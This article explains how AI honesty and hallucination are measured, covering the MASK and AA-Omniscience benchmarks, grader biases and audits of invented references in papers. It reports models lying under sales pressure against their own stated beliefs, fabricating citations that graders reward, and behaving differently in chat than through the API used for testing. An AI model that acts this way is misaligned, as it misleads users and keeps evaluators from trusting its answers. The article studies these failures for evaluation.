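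Graders can also reward an answer for looking well supported. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that an invented reference looks as good as a real one to anyone who doesn't check it, and that most training and testing skips the check because it is expensive. Language models used as graders also have their own biases. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published findings on 20 newer models and found that model judges still favored longer answers, though less than before, and favored their own writing more strongly.

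A developer can test a grader by rewriting some wrong answers in a more polished style, without changing the facts, and seeing whether the marks go up. A strict rule about invented facts also helps. In a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, graders compare everything a model produces with the source documents and give no credit to work that contains a material invention, even if it meets every other requirement.

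Finally, an improvement may hold only in the format used for training. Rewards for accurate confidence produced a far smaller calibration error on the training task than on other tests, and GPT-5.2 invented readings from missing charts much more often when the prompt demanded a number. Results can also depend on how a tester accesses the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that chatbots behaved very differently in their ordinary chat window than through the API, where most automated testing takes place. Testers can look for fragile results by changing the form of a question while keeping its content. For example, Artificial Analysis's AA-Symmetry test checks whether a model's decision stays consistent when the options are reordered or reworded, or when the question is negated.

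A model may look more honest on an open-ended test than on a multiple-choice one only because the open-ended test lets it decline to answer. A similar difference in format once led psychologists to misread their results. Eyewitness researchers trusted free recall more than recognition from a set of options, yet laboratory studies found that recognition gave better results. Koriat and Goldsmith noticed that people doing free recall could leave things out, whereas people doing recognition usually had to answer every question. When both groups could skip questions, their accuracy was virtually identical.

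### Honesty and accuracy in MASK

A low error rate doesn't show that a model is honest, since a model that can give the correct answer may still give a different one. The MASK benchmark, published in March 2025 by Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests for this by comparing a model's answers about the same fact with and without pressure to lie.

Suppose a prompt makes the model a sales assistant for a vitamin company, and a customer asks whether vitamin C cures colds. The tester records the reply, then asks the model the same question several times in neutral conversations. If the neutral answers agree, the MASK benchmark treats them as the model's belief. Honesty depends on whether the reply to the customer matches that belief, and accuracy depends on whether the belief matches the facts.

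| Neutral answer | Reply to the customer | Honest? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, it doesn't | No, it doesn't | Yes | Yes |
| No, it doesn't | Yes, it does | No | Yes |
| Yes, it does | Yes, it does | Yes | No |
| Yes, it does | No, it doesn't | No | No |

The model in the last row tells the customer the truth but still counts as dishonest, because what it says contradicts its own neutral answer. The model in the third row is wrong but not dishonest, like the librarian who passed on a misprint in the catalogue.

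Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that many leading models of the time readily lied under pressure. On a benchmark that measured only accuracy, the larger models would have appeared more truthful.

"Belief" here means only an answer that the model gives consistently when nobody is pressuring it. Some critics might also say that a model playing a sales assistant is following instructions to act a part, but that defence is weaker because the customer doesn't know it is an act.

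MASK does not detect confabulation. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, so it had no consistent answer to contradict and could not lie about it in MASK's sense. MASK also does not count declining to answer as a lie, so an evasive model can do well. The two-pass test covers both cases, but it would miss a model that answered truthfully in neutral tests and lied to customers. A developer who wants faithful reports therefore needs both tests.

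### Scores on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience is a large test of whether models know facts and admit when they don't. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The current version has 3,000 private questions with open answers, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and the models take it without search or other tools. Its main measures are:

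- **Accuracy**, the share of all questions answered correctly. This is report quantity in the terms used here.
- **Hallucination rate**, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.
- **Net score**, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It runs from −100 to 100, and a refusal counts as 0.

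The three imaginary models show how differently these measures behave:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (original) | 54% | 35% | 38 |
| B | 54% | 13% | 48 |
| C | 36% | 6% | 32 |

C has the lowest hallucination rate of the three but also the lowest net score, because it withheld so many right answers. The net score seems the better guide, although using it assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good.

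Artificial Analysis reported in June 2026 that MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on an earlier version of the test, at 1%. A program that always output "I don't know" would have had a rate of 0%. Artificial Analysis bases 10% of its overall Intelligence Index on accuracy on this test and 5% on avoiding hallucinations, and the program would receive the full 5%.

At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first by net score, with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Carbon at 11%.

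The definitions make it possible to work out some missing figures:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined | Accuracy of full answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | about 93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 76% |

Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers, but more than four times as many wrong ones. It would score higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point. Argon was even more cautious. It was not among the top three by net score, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

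None of this shows whether Carbon is more like B or C. The test has no forced pass, so nobody can tell how many of the declined questions Carbon could have answered.

Even so, models have clearly improved. When the test was new, in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The October 2026 version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise from 13 to 54 probably understates the progress.

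### Invented references in published papers

Invented references are easier to count than most fabrications, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint sites, which host papers not yet published in a journal, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles.

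The researchers searched for each title in two large databases of academic work, used a language model to clean up the titles that had no match, and looked for the rest in Google Scholar. Some real references always go unmatched, for example because of a typing error. But the share without a match was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose, so they attributed only the increase to language models.

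By August 2025, this increase was 0.21% to 0.39% of references in three of the collections and 1.91% in SSRN, which hosts mostly social science and law papers. The steepest growth began in mid-2024. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

The method produces an estimate for the whole literature but cannot show who or what invented a particular reference. The link to language models is still fairly convincing, because the increase was larger in fields and papers whose wording showed more signs of AI use. The total is probably too low, because the search checks only whether a title exists and so misses real papers cited for findings they do not contain.

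Most of the affected papers contained a few invented references among many real ones, which suggests that their authors accepted a model's suggestions without checking each one. When an invented reference named a real researcher, that researcher had on average 69% more publications than those named in comparable real references. This fits the experiments on familiar names, in which a well-known name made a model more likely to answer without knowing the fact.

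Journals caught few of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 preprints that had contained unmatched references and estimated that 85% of the invented references were still there.

### Why papers can get worse while models improve

The newest models seem to invent references much less often. In 2023, William Walters and Esther Isabelle Wilder found that 55% of the citations in short literature reviews by GPT-3.5 were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models and found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented citations, though some other models still invented them.

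Queen and Zou's study classes a finding as "expired" when the trend across models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. By September 2026, that applied to 44% of the 50 findings, including the one on fake citations, though some models may still produce them. Invention in specialised subjects, and of software packages that don't exist, had weakened but not expired. Asking for references on a narrow topic is closer to those cases than to asking for a short literature review.

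These results don't contradict the rise in fake references in published papers, partly because they cover different periods. The audit of papers stops in August 2025, before the release of the models that did best in the Stanford tests. Publication adds a further delay, usually 100 to 200 days from submission, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. An article submitted in September 2026 would appear between about December and April, and its author may have chosen the references months before submitting it.

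The number of fakes also depends on how many references people take from models. Suppose authors take 100,000 references from a model that invents 20% of them. That gives 20,000 fakes. If they later take a million from a model that invents 5%, the number rises to 50,000. Use seems to be growing. Nature (2026) describes surveys in which more and more researchers use language models to search the literature and format bibliographies.

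Not everyone uses the best models. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten commercial models and concluded that newer models improved at some companies but not at others. None of the models added formal citations unless the prompt requested them, so the fabricated citations were responses to requests that a model could have declined.

The same paper suggests filtering out fakes by keeping only the citations that at least three models gave, which raised the share of real ones from 16.5% to 95.6%. This should work as long as different models invent different references, but it could fail if they all learn the same fake from published papers. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar that match no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them. A researcher who looks up such a title will find it listed, and may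 cite it again without using a model. Opening the paper is therefore safer than checking that its title appears in a search.
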